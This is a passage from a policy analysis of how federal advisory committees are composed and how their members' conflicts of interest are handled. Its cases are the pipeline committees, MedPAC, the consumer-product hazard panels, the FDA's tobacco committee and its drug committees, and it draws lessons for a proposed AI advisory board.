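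The current limits still allow public members with close ties to the industry. The section does not define "significant", and up to four of the five may have smaller interests. It has no look-back period, so a pipeline executive could retire, sell her shares and join as a member of the public. The technical requirements make such an appointment more likely, because public members, like all the others, must have experience in pipeline safety regulation or be technically qualified to evaluate safety standards or risk management. Many people with that background gained it at pipeline companies.

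The Secretary must also consult industry representatives before filling the industry seats, and national organisations of state regulators before choosing the two required state officials. The law names no equivalent groups to consult about the public seats.

An agency can fill some of these gaps itself. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's charter for the gas committee (PHMSA, 2024) requires one public member to represent pipeline workers' safety and another to represent the reduction of environmental harm. The department can drop these requirements when it writes a new charter, but only Congress can change the five-five-five split.

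The fixed shares did not protect members from dismissal. *DOT purges pipeline safety advisory committees to focus 'on what matters'* (Tiernan, 2025) reported that the Transportation Department dismissed every member of both committees in mid-August 2025. PHMSA's rosters from that month, *Gas Pipeline Advisory Committee (GPAC)* (2025) and *Liquid Pipeline Advisory Committee (LPAC)* (2025), list all 30 seats as vacant.

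A department spokesperson told Tiernan that its advisory committees were overdue for a "refresh". The spokesperson said many had not met for more than a year and some had a "DEI and climate agenda". The two pipeline committees had met that January, though. Richard Kuprewicz, an engineer who had held a public seat on the liquid committee, pointed out that the department's own designated officer schedules the meetings, but he acknowledged that members served at the Secretary's discretion. The main trade association for interstate gas pipelines had no concerns about the dismissals but said the new committee would need pipeline operators on it, which the statute already required.

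Since 2016 the law has required the Secretary to fill any empty seat within 60 days, which in this case meant by mid-October 2025. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the department asked for nominations by October 2. But OK Energy Today's *Commissioner David named to federal advisory committees* (2026) reported only in March 2026 that Kim David, an Oklahoma utility regulator, had received a government seat on each committee. Unless someone else held those two seats in between, they stayed empty for about five months past the deadline. The section of the law that sets the deadline provides no penalty for missing it.

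An empty committee does not necessarily stop the department from issuing rules. The Secretary must send each proposed standard to the relevant committee, which has 90 days to report on whether it is technically feasible, reasonable, cost-effective and practicable. After that, the Secretary may issue the standard. An earlier version of the law said the Secretary could do so whether or not the committee had reported, and Congress's drafters later cut those words as unnecessary. It is less clear whether sending a proposal to a committee with no members satisfies the duty to consult one.

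When the committees do have members, the law requires the Secretary to publish each report with any minority views, and to publish reasons for rejecting a committee's conclusions. Five public members who lose a vote can therefore put their objections on the record before the Secretary decides.

By March 2026 the committees had new members. PHMSA's *Gas Pipeline Advisory Committee (GPAC)* (2026) lists executives from NiSource and Carrera Gas Companies among the industry members. The public members include James Burgess, a training director at a firefighters' association, and Howard Elliott, who led PHMSA during President Trump's first term. PHMSA's *Liquid Pipeline Advisory Committee (LPAC)* (2026) lists executives from Enterprise Products and Colonial Pipeline among the industry members, and Robert Gilbert, who chairs the civil engineering department at the University of Texas, among the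 public members. David and a Michigan regulator, David Chislea, hold government seats on both committees.

The law limits public members' financial interests but does not require them to be independent of the agency they advise. Elliott was therefore eligible for a public seat even though he had once led PHMSA. Heads of advocacy groups are eligible too, and Bill Caram, who runs the Pipeline Safety Trust, served on the liquid committee until the dismissals. A Secretary can therefore greatly change the views of the public third without breaking the rule.

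### The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission advises Congress on what Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, should pay for care. The Social Security Administration's *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission* describes the commission as an agency of Congress. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, appoints the commission's 17 members.

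Hospitals and doctors know what care costs, but they also receive the payments, so Congress wanted them on the commission without letting them control it. *42 USC 1395b6* requires members to include physicians and other health professionals, employers, insurers and other payers, researchers, and representatives of consumers and the elderly. It also bars people "directly involved in the provision, or management of the delivery" of services covered by Medicare from making up a majority.

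On a commission of 17, the cap allows at most eight providers, so they lose if all the other members oppose them. The cap is the same however senior or well-informed the providers are, and the Comptroller General doesn't have to judge whether each one can be impartial. Hospitals, doctors and nursing homes also compete for the same Medicare budget, so providers are not a single bloc.

The cap depends heavily on who counts as "directly involved". If the Comptroller General appointed eight serving hospital executives and one who had retired the month before, nine of the 17 members would have spent their careers running hospitals, but only eight would count toward the cap. A consultant who advises hospitals might not count, and an executive at a drug manufacturer probably would not. The law also requires the Comptroller General to set up a system for members to disclose conflicts publicly, which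 would at least let others see ties that the cap does not cover.

A similar cap would allow Roster A, the invented membership for Warner's board, because developer employees hold seven of its 14 seats, which is not a majority. If one of the other members resigned, developer employees would hold seven of 13 seats, and the board would break the rule until someone filled the vacancy. A cap works better with an odd number of seats, or when it sets a fraction such as one third.

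Groups outside the list have asked to join it. In 1999 members of Congress introduced two bills, S. 1529 and H.R. 3271, to add people with expertise in manufacturing and distributing finished medical goods, according to GovInfo's *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission*. The law still does not mention that expertise. In the 2003 law that created Medicare's prescription drug benefit, Congress did add experts in the economics of drugs or in drug benefit programmes. A list of named groups invites this kind of lobbying, because leaving a group out can look like deciding that its knowledge is unimportant.

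Expanding a board also changes how many members a cap allows. The commission began with 15 members, at most seven of whom could be providers. A U.S. House report on H.R. 4377, a 1998 bill, recommended adding commissioners, and Congress raised the total to 17 that year. This made room for an eighth provider, though the cap's wording stayed the same.

### The Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that regulates household products, must convene a Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel before it starts writing a rule about a product's risk of causing cancer, birth defects or gene mutations. The panel reviews the science on whether a substance in the product causes such harm. Each panel deals with a particular question, so there are no permanent members.

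Under 15 U.S.C. 2077, a panel has seven members and industry has no seat. The president of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of leading scientists, nominates three candidates for each seat, and the commission must choose from those 21. Candidates must have shown that they can assess the risks toxic substances pose to human health. They may not receive pay from, or have a "substantial financial interest" in, any manufacturer, distributor or retailer of a consumer product. They also may not work for the federal government, except at the National Institutes of Health or two federal toxicology programmes.

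Splitting nomination from selection makes it harder for either side to control the result. The agency can appoint only people on the academy president's list, but it decides which seven of the 21 will serve. That leaves it considerable choice. If the candidates disagreed about how much weight to give animal studies, for example, the agency could pick seven from the same side.

The ban on industry pay covers any consumer product, so a toxicologist who consults for a furniture maker could not join a panel on toys. But a company that sells chemicals only to other manufacturers might not count as making a consumer product, even if its chemicals end up in toys. A scientist paid by a trade association could also argue that she was eligible, because the association is not itself a manufacturer. The law has no look-back period, and it does not address bias.

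This design depends on the agency finding enough expertise outside the industry. That is plausible in toxicology, since universities and government laboratories can study a chemical once they have a sample. It is less plausible for unreleased AI models, unless the government gets access to them, as it would under Warner's bill.

The Transportation Department can generally issue a standard once 90 days have passed, even if the pipeline committee is empty, but the law bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission from beginning a rule on these risks without a panel's report. Officials who oppose such a rule can therefore block it by never appointing a panel.

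In 2008 Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to appoint a panel on phthalates, chemicals that make plastic softer, and temporarily banned some of them in children's products while the scientists worked. The panel began in 2010 and reported in July 2014, and the commission issued its final rule in October 2017.

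## The tobacco committee: industry seats without a vote and a lawsuit over independent experts

In 2009 Congress gave the tobacco industry three seats without a vote on the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, whereas it had given industry no seat on the Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel. The committee advises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines and gained authority over tobacco the same year. Two cigarette companies later sued over the committee's membership, accusing its independent experts of earning money from the industry's opponents and competitors.

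### Twelve seats and nine votes

The committee's statute, which appears in FDA's *Section 917 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, divides the 12 seats as follows:

- seven doctors, dentists, scientists or other health professionals, who vote;
- one employee of federal, state or local government, who votes;
- one representative of the general public, who votes;
- one representative each of tobacco manufacturers, small tobacco manufacturers and tobacco growers, who do not vote.

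The three industry members "serve as consultants" to the other nine, and the chair must be one of the nine.

Voting members may not receive "any salary, grants, or other payments or support" from a business that makes, distributes, markets or sells tobacco products. The ban covers their time on the committee and the 18 months before they join. Even a small research grant from a cigarette company would disqualify a scientist. The rule for most public members of the pipeline committees is looser and bars only "significant" financial interests.

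The ban does not apply to industry members, so the FDA can appoint people with current inside knowledge. In March 2026 the manufacturers' representative was Maria Gogova, chief scientific officer at a subsidiary of the cigarette company Altria, according to the FDA's *Roster of the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee*. Under California's SB 1047, someone in her position probably could not have taken the AI-industry seat. Congress let such people join the tobacco committee without a vote, so Gogova can explain how a company makes a product or point out an error in a draft, but she cannot help decide what the committee recommends.

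The payment ban covers only money from tobacco businesses. Throughout her time on the committee, a scientist could take fees from both a drug company that sells nicotine patches and a law firm that sues cigarette makers without breaking this rule.

Other rules do cover that money. The voting members are special government employees, so they must follow section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. It covers financial interests opposed to the tobacco industry as well as those aligned with it.

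### The three members the companies challenged

The FDA considered nearly 100 nominees and announced the first nine voting members in March 2010. It had asked them to confirm that they had taken no tobacco money in the previous 18 months, and it checked for other conflicts before each meeting. Tobacco companies objected to three of the nine. Judge Richard Leon described the three members' ties in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014).

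| Member | Ties to makers of stop-smoking products | Pending tobacco cases that listed him as a witness, June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Neal Benowitz, University of California, San Francisco | Consulted for affiliates of Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, including while on the committee | 585 |
| Jack Henningfield, Pinney Associates | Consulted for GlaxoSmithKline and others, including while on the committee; part-owned a company developing a nicotine replacement product | 350 |
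| Jonathan Samet, University of Southern California (chair) | Received grants from GlaxoSmithKline, including in 2010, and regular fees from Pfizer until 2009; consulted for neither while on the committee | 2 |

All three had testified for lawyers suing tobacco companies. The FDA rejected the objections, and Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, which both made menthol cigarettes, sued the agency in February 2011.

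Congress had ordered the committee to report on menthol within its first year, so the FDA knew when it chose the members that menthol would be their first subject.

In its final report, adopted in July 2011, the committee concluded that menthol cigarettes made people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, and that removing them from the market would benefit public health. But it found too little evidence to conclude that a menthol cigarette was more harmful than a non-menthol one, and did not recommend a particular regulation. Lawyers suing over menthol cigarettes would presumably have preferred a finding of greater harm, so the report did not serve the witnesses' interests on every point.

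### Judge Leon's ruling

In July 2014 Judge Leon of the federal trial court in Washington ruled for the companies. They had not accused anyone of breaking the ban on tobacco money, but Leon held that the general conflict laws also applied and that the FDA had been wrong to find no conflict under them.

One dispute was over consulting. A government ethics official had advised that even a complete ban on menthol cigarettes could not be assumed to increase demand for stop-smoking products. Leon wrote that this conclusion "defies common sense". Between 28% and 34% of US cigarette smokers smoked menthols. If menthols were banned, some of these people would try to quit, drug companies would sell more products to help them, and those companies would want more advice from their consultants.

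The tobacco companies' own description of the market supported part of this argument. They had told the court that makers of stop-smoking products were "in direct competition" with them, as the legal scholar Micah Berman pointed out in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on FDA Tobacco Litigation*. Berman found this remarkable because the industry had long claimed not to care whether people quit.

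Even so, a consultant would have earned more only if the FDA had acted on the report, smokers had bought the products, and the manufacturers had hired the same experts again. An effect can be direct without being immediate, but reasonable ethics officials could have disagreed about whether this one was too speculative.

Leon's finding on courtroom testimony was stronger. The FDA had asked only whether the committee's work would affect an expert's fees in a given case. Leon thought this was too narrow for Benowitz and Henningfield, who had testified about menthol before and could expect to give similar evidence in many more cases. A report that contradicted their testimony would have given defence lawyers something to use against them as soon as it came out, even if the FDA never regulated menthol.

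He also limited his ruling, writing that conflict laws could not disqualify "every scientist who has ever testified as an expert witness". He distinguished these two because they had testified repeatedly on the subject the committee was considering and had committed to do so again. He did not find that Samet's two pending cases created a financial conflict.

Leon did find that all three members appeared to have conflicts. He faulted the FDA for never addressing that question and treated criticism in the press as strong evidence. This part of the ruling is harder to defend, because a company that wanted to remove an expert could help create such evidence by complaining publicly.

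Leon ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the menthol report. The FDA appealed but had to comply in the meantime, so it rescreened every voting member under his broader criteria. In March 2015 it announced that Samet, Claudia Barone, Joanna Cohen and Suchitra Krishnan-Sarin had left, according to a statement published by CSP Daily News. Three new members joined, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA changes TPSAC membership to address conflicts of interest*.

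Benowitz and Henningfield had already left the committee, so Samet was the only challenged member affected by the order. The companies had not challenged the other three members who departed. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2015), an advocacy group, said the ruling and the FDA's "overly cautious interpretation" of it had both deprived the agency of leading scientists.

### Why the appeals court threw out the case

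In January 2016 three judges of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit unanimously vacated Leon's decision. They held that the companies lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of harm that allows someone to sue in federal court. The judges did not decide whether any member had a conflict of interest.

A plaintiff must show an "actual or imminent" injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Leon had found that the companies met this test. Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the appeals court in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016), found all three of their claimed injuries too remote and uncertain.

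The companies argued that a biased committee made it more likely that the FDA would restrict menthol. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the FDA had broken conflict-of-interest rules meant to protect the companies, so they did not have to prove that following the rules would have changed the outcome. But they still had to show that harm was imminent, and the FDA had not issued a final rule. It only had to consider the committee's report, along with public comments and other evidence. If it did propose a rule, the companies could object that the report was biased, and they could challenge a final rule in court.

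**Access to trade secrets.** The committee had received confidential information from the companies, which feared that the three members would pass it to competitors or use it when testifying. The companies proved that members had seen the information, but not that anyone had misused it or was about to. Disclosing it would have been a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and courts are reluctant to assume that people will break the law.

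The tobacco companies claimed that the three experts had shaped the committee's menthol report to support their own testimony and consulting. The companies pointed to hundreds of pending cases but did not show how many involved menthol, and they could identify only two with a menthol smoker. In one case Henningfield had mentioned the report but said that his testimony on menthol would have been the same without it, which the companies did not dispute. The court said the companies could challenge the report when cross-examining the experts. It also found no evidence that the report was about to damage the companies' reputations.

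Lorillard had claimed a fourth injury, a fall in its share price, but dropped it after merging with R.J. Reynolds's parent company.

The companies also conceded at the hearing that they might have had no case if the FDA had granted the three members waivers, which would have acknowledged their conflicts of interest. The agency had instead found no conflicts to waive, and the companies challenged that finding.

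The decision vacated both of Leon's orders, so the FDA could use the menthol report again and no longer had to change the committee. Leon's reasoning no longer had legal force, but the appeals court had not found fault with his account of the members' ties or his reading of the conflict laws. Lawyers were unsure what would come next, though Cormier and Clissold (2016), in *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*, expected the fight to continue.

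### Whether courts should police membership

The companies had also argued that the committee broke FACA's requirement of fair balance because some members held scientific views that no other members offset. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had supported the FDA in the trial court on behalf of itself and 13 other organisations. It replied that FACA neither requires nor permits a court to judge whether experts' scientific views are balanced (Public Citizen, *Lorillard, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*).

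A practical reason for that position is that a judge trying to balance scientific views would need to know which disagreements were legitimate and how many members should hold each view. If nearly all specialists agreed that a product was harmful, requiring equal numbers on both sides would make the committee less representative of the science.

Leon decided the case on conflicts of interest, which let him avoid the question of fair balance. He called that question "thornier" and cited a 1989 case in which three appeals judges had each answered it differently. One thought that courts could not review balance, another that they could but should defer to the official making the appointments, and the third that the plaintiffs had a valid claim. In a 2008 case about trade committees, a different appeals court took the first view. Smith (2008) wrote in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S.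 Trade* that FACA and the trade law gave judges "no meaningful standards to apply".

The Washington Legal Foundation, which generally supports business in court, sided with the companies on appeal. *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Uphold Challenge to FDA's Appointment* (2015) argued that affected businesses should be able to challenge appointments of people with financial conflicts. After the companies lost, the foundation said its brief had warned that blocking such cases would end all meaningful judicial enforcement of laws meant to keep federal decisions impartial.

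These arguments are partly compatible. Public Citizen's was about opinions, while the foundation's was about money, which a court can assess more easily. A judge can find out whether a drug company paid a member without deciding who is right about menthol. The foundation's case for judicial review is therefore stronger for conflicts of interest than for balance.

Berman still worried that lawsuits over appointments alone could disrupt many of the FDA's about 50 advisory committees. He wrote that excluding consultants and expert witnesses would also "dramatically thin the pool", because the agency wants the same expertise that lawyers and companies pay for.

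The foundation was right that the ruling left a gap, but overstated its size. A company can still raise a member's conflict when it challenges a final rule. But if an agency publishes a damaging report and never regulates, the company may have no way to challenge the appointments in court. People who think a board is too close to industry face the same obstacle. Williams cited a 1977 decision that rejected a challenge to the membership of the National Petroleum Council, partly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the agency acted on the council's recommendations.

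The outcome for an AI board could depend on how closely its advice was tied to a legal duty. If officials used a threshold recommended by Warner's board to require a company to hand over a model, the company would suffer a much more immediate injury than the cigarette makers did. Advocacy groups that thought developer employees had set the threshold too high might find it harder to show that the decision had harmed them in particular.

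### What counts as independent

Benowitz, Henningfield and Samet were independent of the tobacco industry in the sense the committee's statute required. But two of them had continuing paid work that depended partly on tobacco products being harmful or on smokers wanting to quit. According to Williams, the challenged members had charged as much as $50,000 to $60,000 to testify in a case.

Such income does not prove that money shaped their advice, since an expert may oppose an industry because of the evidence and only later be offered paid work by its opponents. But a scientist paid by the industry could also have formed their views from the evidence first, and conflict rules generally do not require proof that a member's advice has changed. Large and continuing fees from the industry's opponents are therefore a reason for concern if a fee from a cigarette company is.

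Rules about payments do not exclude people who have strong opinions but no financial stake. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014) had complained about this kind of bias on a medical-device panel that the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government, had set up for the FDA. The institute cited conflict-of-interest rules as its reason for including nobody who had made a device or sought FDA approval through the process under review. Yet it appointed someone from Public Citizen's litigation group, which had long wanted to end that process.

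Paid work against an industry could also create a conflict of interest on an AI board. Suppose a computer scientist earns most of her outside income by testifying for authors who are suing developers over training data. Under Warner's bill, she would probably count as unaffiliated, since no developer pays her. If the board recommended how developers should document that data, her future fees could depend on its advice. A consultant to a company selling a rival technology might have a similar conflict.

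A ban on payments from developers would not cover the witness or the consultant. Extending it to payments from anyone with a stake in AI would cover them, but it could also exclude most people who have ever advised a company, a campaign group or a court. Leon's distinctions suggest a narrower test based on whether the paid work is continuing, whether it concerns the subject before the board, and whether the board's conclusions could affect future fees.

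### The committee today

The committee still has 12 seats, and members serve terms of up to four years, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee*. It advises on menthol and reviews companies' applications to market a tobacco product as less risky than others. The FDA fills the small manufacturers' seat with a temporary representative, drawn from a pool according to the expertise a meeting needs.

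The FDA has had trouble keeping the voting seats filled. In July 2025 it asked for nominations for five of the nine (FDA, 2025). The March 2026 roster still showed one vacancy and four voting members whose listed terms had ended in January. In October 2026 the agency named new members and asked for more nominations by December 14, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA seeks nominations for the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026).

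One of the new members is Kim "Skip" Murray, a former vape shop owner from Minnesota who campaigns for vaping as a way to quit smoking. Murray holds the general public's voting seat until July 2030, according to *Consumer advocate Skip Murray appointed to advise the FDA* from Clearing the Air, a news site that favours vaping. US law treats e-cigarettes as tobacco products, so the payment ban covers income from running a vape shop, but only during a member's term and the 18 months before it.

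## Drug advisory committees: what financial ties did to votes

Neither court in the tobacco case tried to measure whether outside income had changed anyone's advice. Researchers can measure this for the FDA's drug committees, because members vote in public on specific products and the agency has long announced which members have financial ties to the companies involved. Studies have compared thousands of votes with those ties.

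### How a committee votes and how the FDA screens it

When a company applies to sell a new painkiller, the FDA can ask its committee on anaesthetics and pain drugs to review the application. The committee has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers, and the agency can add temporary members with relevant expertise. A representative of the drug industry may also sit on the committee but, as on the tobacco committee, cannot vote. The company usually presents its case, members of the public may speak, and the committee often votes on whether the FDA should approve the drug.

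*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA agreed with its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval.

Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about investments, jobs, consulting, grants and other interests linked to the topic. If FDA staff find a conflict under section 208, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver. Staff rely on what members report and do not check other sources, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

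In 2007 Congress made waivers harder to get. The law, reproduced in FDA's *Conflicts of Interest*, allowed a member with a conflict to take part only if the committee needed that person's "essential expertise". It also capped the share of places at meetings that members with waivers could fill. The cap was 95% of the 2007 rate in fiscal year 2008 and fell in steps to 75% in 2012. If members with waivers had filled 20% of places in 2007, they could have filled 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012. The FDA could divide the permitted waivers among its centres, so a committee in a field with few unconflicted experts could get more waivers than other committees.

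Congress removed the cap and the essential-expertise test in October 2012, leaving the general tests for waivers under section 208. The U.S. Code still requires the FDA to publish its reasons for each waiver and the size of the member's interest, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. But the public cannot easily check whether the agency treats similar cases alike. The FDA withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts in 2019, and GAO found that it had not published a replacement by March 2026.

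### The first large study of votes

Peter Lurie and his colleagues at Public Citizen examined 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004 for *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). Public Citizen had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 for fuller disclosure. The researchers took members' ties from the statements that officials read aloud at the start of meetings. At 73% of meetings, at least one voting participant had a tie to an affected company. Overall, 28% of voting participants had such a tie, counting each person once per meeting. The FDA rarely excluded anyone, and recusals made up about 1% of committee members' appearances.

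The researchers analyzed votes from 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a particular product. When they recounted without the votes of everyone who had a financial tie, the majority did not change at any meeting.

They also compared the votes of members with and without ties. The table separates ties to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, from ties to its competitors.

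| Members' ties | Meetings where removing their votes made the result less favourable to the drug | More favourable | No change | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without such ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) |
| Competitor | 27 | 5 | 3 | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Either | 31 | 8 | 4 | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, the data are compatible with ties making no difference.

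The middle columns are weaker evidence that financial ties influenced votes than they appear to be. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of those members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 votes to nine, even though they voted like everyone else. Many of the votes in the study were unanimous.

The last column avoids this problem by excluding unanimous votes, but only 11 of the remaining meetings included someone with a tie to the sponsor. The range for sponsor ties is therefore so wide that the study provides almost no evidence about the conflict that most worries the public. A second analysis, by computer simulation, confirmed the result for competitor ties but found no significant difference when both kinds of tie were counted together.

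Financial ties could have affected some individual votes even though no majority changed when members with ties were removed from the count. A typical meeting had about 13 voters, of whom three or four might have ties. If the vote was 9 to 4 in favour and three of the nine had ties, removing those three would still leave a majority of 6 to 4.

Financial ties could matter more in a closer vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place after the study period, and it would not have qualified for the study anyway because the FDA did not classify it as a meeting on a specific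 product.

### Ties to a rival company

The FDA disputed the interpretation of the result for competitor ties. A member who consults for a rival would normally be expected to gain if the committee rejected the sponsor's drug, so voting for the drug goes against that interest. The agency commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), for which Public Citizen supplied its data. The study extended the analysis to 172 votes on drugs, biological products and medical devices, and found no evidence that members tended to vote in line with their own financial interests.

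The FDA was right that a favourable vote does not benefit every drug company, but a competitor's interest is not always clear, because a rival developing a similar drug might welcome the approval of the first one. Lurie and his colleagues had also suggested another explanation, that a tie to any company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. That would be a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and excluding only people with ties to the sponsor would not remove it.

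### Ties to one company and ties to several

Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, used a much larger set of votes to separate these cases. Her 2014 paper, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 voting members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She used a statistical model to compare members with different ties.

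The study reports odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of a favourable vote by another's. The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. To make the results easier to read, the last column below is based on the assumption that a member with no ties votes for the sponsor 60% of the time.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
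|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Financial interests in the sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Interests in the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64%, not statistically distinguishable from 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* later described the research and put the difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, which fits the second row.

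Ties to several companies may matter less because the interests partly offset each other, or because a scientist with many clients depends less on any one of them. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected experts, who then judge each drug on its merits. The study does not establish which explanation is right. Pham-Kanter concluded that "not all ties are alike", as Relias Media quoted her, and that judging advisers by the number of ties would exclude good ones along with bad ones.

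### Why a tie might not cause a vote

The odds ratio of 4.97 doesn't show whether financial ties changed votes, because the ties weren't assigned at random. A company setting up an advisory board for a new heart drug will look for cardiologists who think the drug is promising. If one of them later votes for it, the fee may have influenced her, or the company may have paid her because of an opinion she already held.

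The distinction matters less to an official choosing members than to a researcher, because a seat on the sponsor's advisory board predicts a favourable vote either way. But if the cardiologist was right about the drug before the sponsor paid her, excluding her would make the committee less favourable to the drug without making it more accurate.

The FDA had already excluded some people with large interests, so the studies cannot show how those people would have voted. The studies also don't cover ties that members failed to report. And a member can influence others during the discussion without casting an unusual vote. Lurie and his colleagues tested for this by checking whether committees with more ties were more favourable overall, and found no relationship.

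Researchers would need to know which votes were correct to judge whether conflicts of interest make advice worse. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, used the FDA's final decisions as a benchmark and found that members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. They concluded that limiting such members might lower the quality of committees. But the FDA considers the committee's advice before it decides, so its decision is not an independent check on whether the votes were correct. The report came from a university centre that accepts corporate donations, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on the board overseeing the project.

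*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), a later paper by the same two researchers, found that the link between conflicts and votes depended on how a conflict was defined. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicts were weakly linked to votes for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly linked to votes against it. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The research as a whole gives better grounds for excluding people who advise only the sponsor than for excluding everyone with any tie to the industry.

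### Payments after the vote

A member can have no conflict on the day of a vote and still hope for work from the company later. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller 2018), an investigation for the journal *Science*, examined later payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved from 2008 to 2014. Most received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

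Drug companies also pay many specialists who never serve on a committee, so these totals do not show that anyone was rewarded for a vote. Some of the money was for research rather than personal income. But the figures do show a limit of screening members before a meeting, since a member who only expects to be hired one day has nothing to declare.

### Ties through patient groups and public speakers

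The drug committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who are less likely to take money from companies directly. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the funding of the advocacy groups these members belonged to. (Kanter earlier published as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in a group funded by a drug company. At 11% of the meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review was among the companies funding a representative's group.

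These are probably underestimates, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed a group had no drug company donors if they could not identify any. They did not test whether the ties affected votes. Members often did not disclose the ties at the meetings, and the FDA treats such a tie as a possible appearance problem rather than a financial conflict. It can authorise the member to take part, but it does not publish these authorisations, although it does publish financial waivers. GAO counted 123 authorisations across the agency's committees in fiscal years 2018 to 2024.

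The evidence is more consistent for members of the public who speak at meetings. Gentilini and her colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) describes a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, in which 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict. The FDA has little control over who speaks and only encourages speakers to disclose their ties. The sponsor sometimes pays for their travel. A board that excludes company staff can therefore still hear a good deal of testimony that companies have helped to arrange.

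### Did strict rules leave seats empty?

The FDA opposed limits on waivers before Congress adopted them. In FDAnews' *Eliminating Conflict-of-Interest Waivers Will Threaten System, Says FDA* (2006), an official argued that the limits would deprive the agency of expertise it needed. According to The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers*, an FDA-commissioned study concluded that building committees without conflicts would be slow and expensive and would probably exclude many of the best candidates.

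Lurie and his colleagues were more optimistic that the FDA could find enough people without conflicts if it tried, because seven of the 16 committees in their data had kept the share of voting participants with ties to 20% or less. But the share ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, so experts without conflicts may be much harder to find in some fields. They also mentioned that a meeting on a diabetes drug's heart risks had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict.

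Committee vacancies reached 24% in fiscal year 2012, the last year of the cap, according to the Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. This does not show that the cap caused them. At about the same time, Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reported that recruitment had been especially hard since the 2007 rules, but that the FDA had made progress in filling vacancies. The cap tightened each year, so vacancies would more likely have grown if it were the main cause. Removing the cap did not solve the problem either. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* found that the FDA's drug centre was still struggling to seat the right experts after Congress had relaxed the rules.

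Lost expertise is harder to measure than empty seats, but Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after the 2007 law. Votes for approval also became more common, the opposite of what critics of industry influence would have wanted. This is the strongest evidence that strict rules have drawbacks. However, it comes from comparing the periods before and after the law, and the Obama administration took further steps against conflicts of interest from 2009, so the cap may not be the only cause.

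More recent figures suggest that conflicts keep fairly few invited members away. From June 2018 to September 2024, the FDA issued 2,566 invitations to members of its drug committees, excluding the two that review opioids. GAO counted 123 recusals (about 5% of invitations) and 51 waivers (2%). The cancer committee had 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. These numbers leave out experts the FDA never approached because it already knew about their ties, so they understate how much expertise the rules exclude.

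### What could apply to AI

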